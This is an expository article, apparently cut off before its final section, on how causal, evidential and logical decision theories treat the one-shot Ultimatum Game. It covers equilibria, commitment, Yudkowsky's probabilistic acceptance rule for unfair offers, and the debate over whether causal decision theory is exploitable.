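# Causal decision theory in the one-shot Ultimatum Game

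## Why does causal decision theory accept any positive offer?

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining game for two players. An experimenter provides a sum of money, here $10, and one player, the proposer, offers a share of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. John Harsanyi described the game in 1961, and Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first experiment on it, published in 1982 as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. The game has since become a standard tool for studying how people bargain and what they think is fair.

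According to causal decision theory (CDT), a leading theory of rational choice, one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who follows CDT accepts any positive offer, even a single dollar, so a proposer who knows this can keep nearly everything.

### The game and the used car

Suppose that offers come in whole dollars, and that the proposer offers the responder q and would keep $10 − q. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online explainer, gives the usual conditions. The players meet once, perhaps anonymously, so neither can build a reputation, and each cares only about their own money. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, add common knowledge. Both players know the rules and know that the other wants to maximise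 their own payoff, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Only the proposer's half of the analysis needs common knowledge, since her best offer depends on how she expects the responder to react to it.

Nobody bargains under exactly these conditions, but they isolate a feature of trade between two parties who have no one else to deal with. In Arbital's example, a seller owns the only used car for sale in town, which is worth $5,000 to him, and the only buyer values it at $8,000. Any price from $5,001 to $7,999 leaves both better off, and the sale creates $3,000 of value for them to divide. At $5,001, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999. In an ordinary market, a rival buyer would bid the price up or a rival seller would undercut it. Without rivals, the price depends on what the buyer and seller will each accept.

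If the buyer offers $5,300 and clearly won't go higher, the seller is in the same position as a responder offered $1 of the $10. He can take a tenth of the gain or get nothing. The game models only the final offer, so it only roughly matches real sales, where sellers make counteroffers and people in a small town hear about each other's deals.

### One dollar against nothing

An act's expected utility is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Decision theorists mostly agree on that much and disagree about which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a causal version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to David Lewis in 1972:

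EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

A is an act, and the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. U(A & Sᵢ) is the value of doing A in state Sᵢ, and "A > Sᵢ" stands for the conditional "if I did A, Sᵢ would be the case". To evaluate an act, one multiplies its value in each state by the probability that the world would be in that state if one did the act, then adds up the products. The Alignment Forum's page *Causal decision theories* describes a more pictorial method, in which one imagines the world just as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward from there.

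If the proposer offers $1, the relevant state is "the offer is $1". The responder has seen the offer and cannot change it, so he assigns this state probability 1 whether he accepts or rejects.

EU(accept) = 1 × $1 = $1

EU(reject) = 1 × $0 = $0

Under causal decision theory, the responder should accept any positive offer q, because accepting yields q and rejecting yields nothing. The proposer's share does not affect this comparison, so the responder should accept a dollar whether the total is ten dollars or a million.

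The proposer can do this calculation too, and her offer does affect the response. If the responder takes any positive offer, she keeps $5 by offering $5, $8 by offering $2, and $9 by offering $1. If she offers $0, the responder gets nothing whether he accepts or rejects, so CDT permits either. Her expected payoff is then $10 times the probability that he accepts, which is more than the sure $9 from offering $1 only if that probability is above 90%.

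This indifference explains a small disagreement in the literature. Apt and Simon, who let the proposer divide 100 units, reason backwards from the responder's choice and find two solutions. Either the proposer keeps all 100 and the responder accepts every offer, or the proposer keeps 99 and the responder accepts every offer except zero. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) has only one solution, in which the proposer offers the smallest amount above zero. This is right if one assumes that the responder refuses an offer of zero. The difference matters very little, and the usual convention is the positive offer, with $1 for the responder and $9 for the proposer.

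### Evidential decision theory agrees

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an older rival to CDT, one should choose the act that would be the best news, given what one already knows. EDT's formula uses the ordinary conditional probability P(Sᵢ | A) where CDT's uses P(A > Sᵢ). Arbital illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" treats Oswald's act as news, and is plainly true because we know that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" treats his act as something one might have changed, and is a much stranger claim.

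EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000, so EDT recommends doing that. CDT recommends taking both boxes because this adds $1,000 to whatever the opaque box already contains.

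An EDT responder would also accept $1, even if, as in Newcomb's problem, the proposer had predicted his choice and based her offer on that prediction. Being the sort of person who refuses may be evidence of better offers, but he has already seen this one. The probability that the offer is $1 is therefore 1, whether he conditions on accepting or on rejecting, so EDT compares $1 with $0, just as CDT does. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that an EDT agent who sees the contents takes both boxes, although she would have paid beforehand to commit herself to taking one.

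The old disagreement between CDT and EDT returns if the proposer predicts the responder and then seals her offer in an envelope, and the responder writes down the lowest offer he will take before opening it. For an EDT responder, writing $5 is evidence that the envelope holds $5, and writing $1 is evidence that it holds $1, so writing $5 looks better. For a CDT responder, the contents are already settled, and a minimum of $1 does at least as well as any higher one whatever they are. In the standard game, the responder sees the offer before answering, so CDT and EDT agree. The view that differs from both there is logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories on which one should choose the best output for one's decision procedure, counting its effect on anyone who predicts that procedure.

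### Threats and equilibria

Economists usually derive the $1 offer by looking for an equilibrium, without mentioning CDT. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. The responder's strategy is a policy, a rule that fixes a response to every possible offer.

If the responder's policy is "reject anything below $5" and the proposer offers $5, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The proposer would get nothing if she offered $4 and would keep only $4 if she offered $6, so she has no reason to change her offer. The responder gets $5, and no other policy would get more from that offer. The problem with this equilibrium is easier to see in a smaller game with only two possible offers, of the kind that *Ultimatum game* (Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) analyses. In the table, the offers are $1 and $5, and the proposer's payoff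 comes first in each cell. The perverse policy of accepting $1 but refusing $5 is left out.

| | Accept either offer | Accept only $5 | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $1 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Offer $5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria: the $1 offer to a responder who accepts either amount, and the $5 offer to a responder who accepts only $5. In the second, the proposer offers $5 because the responder would refuse $1, but the responder never has to carry out that refusal.

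Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test to deal with threats like this. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from some point on, including points that the players never reach. Suppose the proposer does offer $1. The remaining subgame is the responder's choice between $1 and nothing. "Accept only $5" has him choose nothing, so the policy fails the test, and only the $1 equilibrium passes. Economists call the policy a non-credible threat because the responder would like the proposer to believe it but would not want to carry it out if she offered $1 anyway.

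Subgame perfection agrees with CDT because both require the responder to do the best he can, taking the offer as fixed.

The usual conclusion is that rational and self-interested players end up at $9 and $1. People often reject low offers, so economists have to decide whether to give up the assumption of rationality or that of self-interest. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) give up self-interest. By "rational" they mean only that people maximise their own preferences given their beliefs and constraints, which someone can do while caring about norms or about what the other player gets. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked had objected that the rejections prove little about preferences, since every division of the money is a Nash equilibrium. Eckel and Gintis reply that an outcome of nothing for both players is not one. That is too strong, because Apt and Simon list such an equilibrium,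 in which the proposer demands everything and the responder rejects every offer. But Eckel and Gintis need only the narrower claim that a self-interested responder never rejects a positive offer he actually receives in a Nash equilibrium. This is true, because he could always gain by accepting it. Rejections of positive offers therefore count against self-interest, whichever equilibrium one prefers.

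### What the verdict leaves open

The assumption that players care only about money comes from the game's setup, not from CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that outcomes must include every consideration relevant to the agent. If someone dislikes risk, for example, the risk belongs in the outcomes of a risky act. Likewise, if a responder dislikes unfairness, the unfairness belongs in the outcome of accepting an unfair offer. Suppose that every dollar by which the proposer comes out ahead bothers the responder as much as losing 50 cents. An offer of $1 puts the proposer $8 ahead, so accepting it is worth $1 − $4 = −$3 to the responder. Accepting $2 is worth $2 − $3 = −$1, and accepting $3 is worth $3 − $2 = $1. Rejecting is worth $0 because both players get nothing. Under CDT, this responder therefore rejects $1 and $2 but accepts $3.

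Expecting to play again also changes the calculation, because rejecting an offer can then affect the next one. Suppose the same two people will play one more round, in which the responder will accept any offer. If he accepts $1 now, he expects $1 again, for a total of $2. If he rejects it, there is some probability p that the proposer decides he is stubborn and offers $5 next time; otherwise she offers $1. Rejecting is then worth $1 + $4p, which is more than $2 if p is above 1/4. This depends on the proposer being unsure what sort of person he is. If she knew he would accept $1 in the last round, nothing he did in the first would change her offer.

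CDT does favour committing to refuse low offers if the responder can make the commitment binding and show it to the proposer before the proposer chooses an offer, because the commitment would then cause a better offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent will pay to bind herself to taking one box if she can do so before the predictor observes her.

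In the standard one-shot game, a responder offered $1 has only that dollar at stake. Critics call an agent who accepts it exploitable, which can mean two different things. In the strong sense, exploitable agents knowingly take deals that lose them money when they could walk away. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for this failing in CDT, and their criterion is that the agent gives up money despite having an option that costs nothing. Accepting $1 does not meet this criterion, because the responder gains a dollar that he would not get by refusing.

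An agent is exploitable in the weak sense if others gain by offering him less because they can predict that he will accept. The CDT responder is exploitable in this sense. Arbital's complaint is that his "easily predictable acquiescence" lowers the offer he receives. A proposer who wants money offers him $1 because she predicts that he will accept it. If she knew that he would refuse anything below $5, she would offer $5, even if she followed CDT herself.

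## How can a responder reject unfair offers so that unfairness does not pay?

Under CDT, a responder in the one-shot game can hold out for a better offer only by binding himself in advance. Under logical decision theory (LDT), he has a reason to refuse low offers even without binding himself. A proposer who can predict him works through his decision procedure before she makes her offer, so how he decides affects how much she offers, and LDT takes this effect into account.

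### Choosing a policy

The proposer compares several possible offers, so she has to predict his response to each of them. In other words, she predicts his policy, and an LDT responder accordingly chooses a whole policy. Arbital's introduction for economists gives a formula for this, which amounts to:

Q(s) = π*(s), where π* is the policy π that maximises Σᵢ U(oᵢ) × P(Q = π ▷ oᵢ)

Q is the decision procedure the agent runs, s is what the agent observes, and the oᵢ are the possible outcomes. P(Q = π ▷ oᵢ) is the probability of outcome oᵢ on the supposition that, as a matter of logic, the procedure outputs policy π. The agent makes this supposition for each policy and works out what would follow, including what anyone predicting the procedure would do. It picks the policy with the best results, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for s.

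The procedure is updateless because the observation comes in last. Wei Dai invented the first theory of this kind. *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to the agent's prior beliefs. If the responder instead started by taking the $1 offer as given, he would accept it, as an EDT responder does. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* lists refusing bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game as one of the distinguishing features of an updateless theory.

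The thought experiment Parfit's Hitchhiker shows why someone might want to decide this way. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift if she promises to pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both CDT and EDT she would not pay. Because she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Before the driver decides, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of not paying.

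The hitchhiker pays after an accurate prediction has already saved her. A responder who refuses $1 is in a worse position, because the proposer has evidently misjudged him or ignored what she knew, and he earns nothing in that game. His policy has to make up for this loss in the games where the proposer judges him correctly. Suppose she offers $5 if she expects him to refuse anything less and $1 if she expects him to accept anything, and she is right with probability a. Refusing everything below $5 then earns him 5a dollars on average, and accepting everything earns him a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − 4a dollars. Refusing is better if a is above 5/9, or about 56%.

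This depends more on choosing a policy than on the special treatment of logic. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the two as separate questions. An agent can evaluate a choice evidentially, causally or functionally ("functional" is close to Arbital's "logical"), and in each case it can choose before or after taking its observation into account. That makes six theories. The updateless versions of CDT and EDT, which choose before considering the observation, both take one box in Newcomb-style problems. A causal theorist who chose policies might therefore refuse $1 as well.

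### The $9 offer

An LDT proposer offers a CDT responder $1, and the responder accepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Ultimatum Game* (2016) describes how an LDT agent that decides by searching for proofs would arrive at this offer. The agent looks first for an offer that provably leaves it with $10, then for one that provably leaves it with $9, and finds that offering $1 does.

Now suppose that a CDT proposer can predict an LDT responder perfectly, and that the responder knows this. If he accepts only offers of at least t dollars, her best offer is t, as long as that leaves her something. He therefore wants t to be as high as possible. If he demanded all $10, she would get nothing whatever she offered and would have no reason to meet his demand, so he settles on $9. She simulates his response to every offer from $1 to $9, finds that he accepts only $9, and offers that.

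LDT does not by itself produce fair splits. An LDT agent takes an equally large share from a CDT agent whether it is the responder or the proposer.

The problem is harder when both players are LDT agents. If an LDT agent does what it would have committed to do, the responder would have committed to accepting only $9 and the proposer to offering only $1, and neither has an obvious claim to have committed first. If a proposer gives in to any responder who has rewritten himself to accept only $9, every responder has a reason to rewrite himself that way. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system, and he suggested an informal one.

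### The acceptance rule

Suppose the responder regards $5 each as fair. One argument for this split is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds the whole $10, so each player averages $5 over the two orders.

The responder wants to make sure that the proposer cannot gain by offering less. If he accepts an offer q with probability p(q), she expects (10 − q) × p(q), and she can have $5 for certain by offering $5. Unfairness does not pay if, for every q below 5,

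(10 − q) × p(q) ≤ 5, or equivalently p(q) ≤ 5/(10 − q)

At exactly 5/(10 − q), the proposer expects $5 whatever she offers and has no reason to be fair. Yudkowsky therefore goes slightly lower, with

p(q) = (5/(10 − q))^1.01

The responder always accepts an offer of $5 or more. If the proposer offers a smaller amount, q, her expected payoff in dollars is 5 × (5/(10 − q))^0.01, which falls very slowly as q falls.

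| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Yudkowsky's page gives $4.98 and $3.32 for the $4 offer, because it rounds the probability to 83% before multiplying.

Refusing every offer below $5 deters low offers much more strongly than the probabilistic rule does, since any low offer then leaves the proposer with nothing. But a proposer who wants money and knows the responder's rule offers $5 in either case, so the probabilistic rule does not get the responder better offers. It helps when the proposer offers less anyway, perhaps through an honest mistake. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later statement of the idea in which Yudkowsky denies that it is about retaliation. The responder removes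 the gain from an unfair offer and tries to destroy as little value as possible beyond that.

A simpler rule is to accept with probability q/10. The proposer then expects q(10 − q)/10, which is highest at q = 5, so this rule also encourages a fair offer. But the responder turns down even a $5 offer half the time, leaving each player with $2.50 on average. If he always accepts $5 and uses q/10 only for lower offers, he takes a $4 offer 40% of the time, compared with 83% under Yudkowsky's rule.

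Yudkowsky's rule barely penalises the proposer. Offering $1 instead of $5 costs her 3 cents on average and costs the responder $4.45, so she might do it out of a slight dislike of him. A small chance that he accepts any offer would also be enough. If a fraction x of responders accept anything and the rest follow the rule, an offer of $1 earns her an average of 4.97(1 − x) + 9x dollars, which is more than $5 once x is above about 0.7%. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about softer responders, whom he calls doves, and suggests that it could justify harsher rejection. With an exponent of 1.16, no whole-dollar offer below $5 would pay even if one responder in ten accepted anything, and the probability of accepting $4 would fall only from 83% to 81%.

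The proposer also has to know the rule and believe that the responder will follow it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who gave their boss such a curve before a performance review. The employee would stay with probability 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if placed on an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. The boss did not see the roll and had declined an offer to set up a random number generator that could be checked afterwards, so the boss had to trust the employee to follow the rule.

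### Honest disagreement about fairness

Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks she deserves $5.50, perhaps because she went to the trouble of making the offer, and so offers $4.50. A responder who refuses anything below $5 leaves them both with nothing, and would do the same if she offered $4.99. Under the acceptance rule, he accepts $4.50 about 91% of the time. On average, she gets just under $5.00 and he gets $4.09, so the disagreement costs them about 92 cents together.

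The idea goes back to a 2013 post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Its example is four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If both players cooperate throughout, the totals are (12, 12), and if both defect throughout, they are (8, 8). Suppose the other player will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and they would get 14. Accepting (9, 14) is better for you than (8, 8), but anyone who could predict you would accept it would never offer you (12, 12).

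Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair and the other player honestly thinks (11, 13) is. If you accept (11, 13), you reward others for having self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky proposes that you can safely accept something like (10, 11) instead. The other player gets 11, less than the 12 they would have had by agreeing with you, so they gain nothing from their view of fairness. They can accept it too, because you get less than the 11 they thought you should have. Both of you do better than at (8, 8).

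The post did not yet use probabilities. A commenter suggested accepting (11, 13) with probability 80% and otherwise defecting throughout. This gives the other player an expected payoff of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which makes them indifferent between the two views of fairness. The later rule adds a small penalty.

Stuart Armstrong's rival solution has no penalty. Each player gets what the other thinks is fair for them, so in the example you get 11 and the other player gets 12. Both do better than at (10, 11), and neither can gain by claiming more, because your claim affects only the other player's payoff. The main objection is that you could therefore reduce the other player's share without reducing your own, out of spite or to extract concessions. One commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Even a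 tiny penalty of Yudkowsky's kind would deter them.

Armstrong's solution also needs a way to discard part of the gains. In the $4.50 case, it would give the proposer $5 and the responder $4.50, wasting only 50 cents. A responder in the Ultimatum Game can only accept the offer or destroy the whole $10, so he has to waste more.

Discouraging dishonesty requires accepting some waste. An outcome is wasteful if someone could do better without anyone else doing worse, and otherwise it is on the Pareto boundary. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, cites his earlier proof that, under a few assumptions, any bargaining system that always reaches this boundary sometimes rewards lying about one's preferences. He adds that such lies can be very effective under standard systems such as the Nash bargaining solution. A player who knows everyone's preferences can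 claim that every deal except her favourite is worse for her than no deal. For example, the car buyer from the previous section could say that the car is worth only $5,002 to her, leaving $5,001 as the only whole-dollar price that seems to benefit both sides.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that belongs to every player's set, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for everyone. Such an outcome always exists if the sets meet certain conditions. In one example, two players could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks that they deserve 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit they fall short of 1.1, the other must fall a tenth of a unit short of 0.8. Together, these conditions give each player about 0.77.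 Armstrong's solution would give them 0.8 each, so the penalties reduce each player's payoff by only about 0.03.

### A responder who demands $9

The proposer also needs a rule, or a responder can take nearly everything by refusing all offers below $9. Yudkowsky suggests that she either offer such a responder $5 regardless, or offer $9 with probability 50% and $1 otherwise. He refuses the $1, so he expects $4.50, less than the $5 he would get by accepting a fair offer. She could raise the probability to 55%, and he would still expect only $4.95. In general, she can meet a demand of d dollars with any probability below 5/d, which keeps his expected payoff below $5.

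She expects at most 55 cents, whereas giving in would have earned her a dollar. As with the responder's rule, the point is to make the demand unprofitable for anyone who can predict her. Yudkowsky would apply this policy even to a simple robot that someone designed to reject everything below $9, because otherwise people would build such robots. He makes an exception for nature, so a farmer should not turn down a harvest just because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain.

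### What the rule leaves unproved

Both rules take the fair split as given, so they work as well for a greedy standard as for a modest one. If the responder considers F his fair share, the acceptance rule becomes p(q) = ((10 − F)/(10 − q))^1.01 for offers below F. With F = 9, he accepts an even split only about 20% of the time, and a proposer who believes him does best by offering $9.

Yudkowsky argues that a shared idea of fairness works like a Schelling point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. Claiming more than others think you deserve gets you less on average, and so does settling for less than they would have given you. That explains why a shared standard would be stable, but not why it should be $5. If everyone thought responders deserved $3, the same reasoning would keep them at $3. The 2013 post acknowledges this and assumes a "magical" definition of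 the fair outcome. Fairness is hard to define partly because utilities have no common scale, so "half the benefit each" has no fixed meaning unless the players agree to count dollars.

No one has derived the rule from LDT either. Arbital's introduction for economists says that LDT has no proven unique solution to the Ultimatum Game, and it describes a case in which LDT's formula gives a bad result. Two players each have a button that costs them both $100 when pressed. One player arranges to press hers unless the other's policy is to cooperate whatever she does. If the other player is an LDT agent, he sees that any other policy would lead her to press it, so he cooperates unconditionally.

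A proposer could use the same trick. Suppose she examines the responder's policy and offers $1 if he would accept every offer, and $0 otherwise. By the formula, his best policy is to accept every offer, so he gets only $1, just as a CDT responder would, whereas the same formula earned him $9 from a proposer who merely reacted to his policy. Arbital argues that a sound theory should have him refuse, at least often enough that she gains nothing from the trick, but calls deriving such a result an open problem.

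### When the proposer can try again

The acceptance rule also assumes that a rejection ends the game. Suppose instead that the proposer can make another offer, and that the responder applies the rule separately to each one. The proposer first offers $1, which the responder accepts 55% of the time, and then offers $5 if he refuses. She expects 0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $5, or about $7.21, and he expects $2.79. If she instead raises her offer by a dollar after each refusal, from $1 up to $5, she expects $8.33 and he expects $1.67.

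The rule fails because a refusal no longer costs her the whole $10. If she expects w after a refusal, the responder needs (10 − q) × p + w × (1 − p) ≤ 5, which gives

p ≤ (5 − w)/(10 − q − w)

When w = 0, the limit is the same as the original. When w = 5, the limit is zero, so a responder who will accept a fair second offer has to reject every unfair first offer. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky gives a related warning about buyers who can get the same offer next door. They lose little by refusing, so the seller has to take their other opportunities into account.

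One repair is for the responder to reject every unfair offer until the proposer makes her final one, and to use the probabilities only then. This works if he can tell which offer is final, but she has a strong incentive to pretend that an early one is. He could instead treat his first refusal as final and reject every later offer, even a fair one. That restores w = 0, but it also rules out good deals when the proposer has an honest reason to come back, such as learning that the goods are worth more than she thought. If he reopens talks for honest reasons, he needs a way to check them, because a proposer who is only testing him can give the same reasons.

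## Does accepting low offers show that causal decision theory is exploitable?

Critics of CDT argue that a responder with a policy of refusing low offers gets better ones, so a theory on which responders should accept low offers is a poor theory of rational choice. Defenders of CDT can ask whether proposers respond to policies, whether a CDT responder could get the better offers some other way, and whether earning less is a sign of irrationality.

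### When refusing pays

Suppose the proposer predicts the responder's policy with probability r and makes the offer that is best for her, and otherwise offers $1. A responder who always accepts gets $1 either way. One who refuses anything below $5 gets $5 if she predicts his policy and nothing if she doesn't. His average is 5r dollars, so refusing is better if r is above 20%.

Yudkowsky's graded acceptance rule is worth following at an even lower r. It also earns $5 from a proposer who predicts it, and it accepts the $1 offer from other proposers about 55% of the time. Its average is therefore 5r + 0.55(1 − r) dollars, which is more than $1 if r is above about 10%. The earlier threshold of 56% was higher because in that example a proposer who misjudged an accepting responder offered him $5.

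The same arithmetic also supports greedy demands, so earnings alone don't justify fairness. If the proposer gives in to any demand that leaves her something, a responder who refuses everything below $9 earns 9r dollars on average, which is more than the graded rule earns once r is above about 12%.

If r is zero, an LDT responder should take the dollar too. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an online essay, imagines a bot that always offers 5% of the money and points out that even an updateless responder would want to accept. The same is true with a human proposer whose offer does not depend on this particular responder. Suppose she offers $4 because she has read that most people refuse $1. She would have offered him $4 even if he accepted everything, so his own policy does not raise her offer. Under LDT, his policy matters only to the extent that the people she read about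 decide the way he does.

How the proposer makes her prediction may matter under CDT as well. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how a predictor in Newcomb's problem could work. A predictor who relied on statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and Neal argues that taking both boxes is then the right choice. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. In that case, someone making the decision could not tell whether they were real or simulated, and Neal argues that CDT then recommends taking one box.

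This reasoning carries over to the Ultimatum Game. Suppose a responder offered $1 thinks there is a probability s that he is a simulation the proposer is using to choose her real offer, and he cares only about what the real responder earns. Refusing causes her to offer $5 if he is the simulation, but costs him the dollar if he is real. Refusing is therefore worth 5s dollars and accepting is worth $1, so a CDT responder should refuse if s is above 20%. On this view, CDT and LDT disagree mainly about proposers who predict well without simulating anyone.

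### Binding oneself in advance

A CDT responder who expects an offer of $1 would pay up to $4 beforehand for a visible, binding arrangement that raised the offer to $5. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives an example with $100 to divide, in which the responder promises a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99. She needs someone else to enforce the commitment, because once she had accepted a cent, she would have no reason to keep a private vow to throw her money away.

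Brian Skyrms's *Commitment* (2008) illustrates the same difficulty with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks or anyone tampers with it. The tampering trigger is there to stop the builders, who would want to switch the machine off after an attack. The machine deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

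LDT's supporters see a CDT agent's need for commitment devices as a kind of inconsistency. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem pays $10 to hire a gunman who will shoot him if he takes both boxes. Once the predictor has left, he pays another $10 to send the gunman away. An LDT agent takes one box without hiring anyone and saves $20.

This example is weaker than it looks, because it only works if the agent doesn't expect the chance to dismiss the gunman. If he knew about it in advance, he would realise that the predictor could foresee the dismissal, and he would not hire the gunman. The story shows that a CDT agent's preferences change over time, but he does not knowingly accept a loss.

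Defenders of CDT reply that choosing a disposition is different from choosing an act. The responder's disposition can affect the proposer's offer before she makes up her mind, but nothing he does afterwards can affect it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, critics of CDT, accept this reply for Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses causal control over the opaque box at a definite moment. The Ultimatum Game also has such a moment, when the proposer commits to an offer.

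Other philosophers deny that the two questions should have different answers. David Gauthier argued in 1989 that in Newcomb-like problems one should evaluate plans rather than single decisions. On this view, if refusing unfair offers was the best plan, the responder should carry it out when offered $1. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar version of CDT, in which an agent follows whatever policy he would have committed himself to at the outset. But it is hard to say when the outset was. Suppose an agent chooses on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the outset is his first decision, he should take one box, but only because he had the peppermint choice before the predictor examined him. By the same reasoning, whether a responder should refuse $1 could depend on whether he had some trivial choice to make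 before the proposer assessed him.

LDT avoids this problem because it counts a policy's effect on a prediction no matter how long ago the predictor made it. But LDT requires an account of what would follow if one's decision procedure had a different output, and nobody has a general one.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long asked those who take both why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace an influential answer to James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT. The answer is that the CDT agent made the best of a worse situation, because the opaque box was already empty and taking both boxes earned $1,000 more than taking one. Likewise, a responder offered $1 can do no better than accept it. A responder who is known to refuse low offers gets $5 because the proposer makes him a different offer, not because he responds better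 to the same one.

Arbital replies that the CDT agent cannot blame his low payoff on a rigged game. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker leaves people behind if they won't pay, and the proposer offers $1 to people who will take it. Both are acting in their own interests, and they care only about what an agent would do, not which theory he follows. This is a good answer to the complaint that the world punishes rational people, but it doesn't answer Joyce's main point, which concerns what the responder can still change once he has the offer.

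Comparing earnings is also an unreliable test of decision theories in general. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that for any decision theory, one can invent a problem that rewards people simply for following a different one, so no theory earns the most in every problem. They set themselves the harder task of finding a case where a CDT agent loses money even though he could have walked away.

### Paying to lose

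In their example, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so his expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Under CDT he should buy a box anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Since his choice can't change what is in the boxes, he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has paid, he treats his choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably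 empty.

The buyer will even pay to avoid the sale. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer accepts because he cannot bind himself to refuse both boxes and knows that he will otherwise buy one and lose $0.25 on average. He would have lost nothing by turning down both offers.

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance. This matters because defenders of CDT might say that nobody could predict him well enough. At 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still gain about 5 cents per sale. The buyer could toss a coin, but under CDT he never strictly prefers to, and a seller who could see him toss it could empty both boxes.

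Another defence, as with the gunman, is that Monday's choice and Tuesday's choice are different questions. It is much less convincing here, because the prediction came before both choices and the buyer loses no causal control in between. If he follows the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he saves the $0.20, but this does not help in the original version, where he makes only one decision. A more promising repair lets him use several probability distributions and judge each option by whichever is worst for that option. He then buys neither box, since each might well be empty, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

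The responder in the Ultimatum Game suffers no such loss. He can see the dollar, gets exactly what he expects, and has no reason to regret accepting it. If he foresees a $1 offer, he won't pay more than $1 to play, so nobody can make money by charging him for entry. An agent can also avoid the loss in Adversarial Offer without rejecting low offers. An EDT agent refuses both of the seller's boxes but accepts the $1 offer, and so does a CDT agent with the repair just described. Cases like Adversarial Offer make CDT exploitable in the strong sense, whereas the Ultimatum Game shows only that it is exploitable in the weak sense, in which others offer the responder less because they know he will take it.

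### How often people refuse

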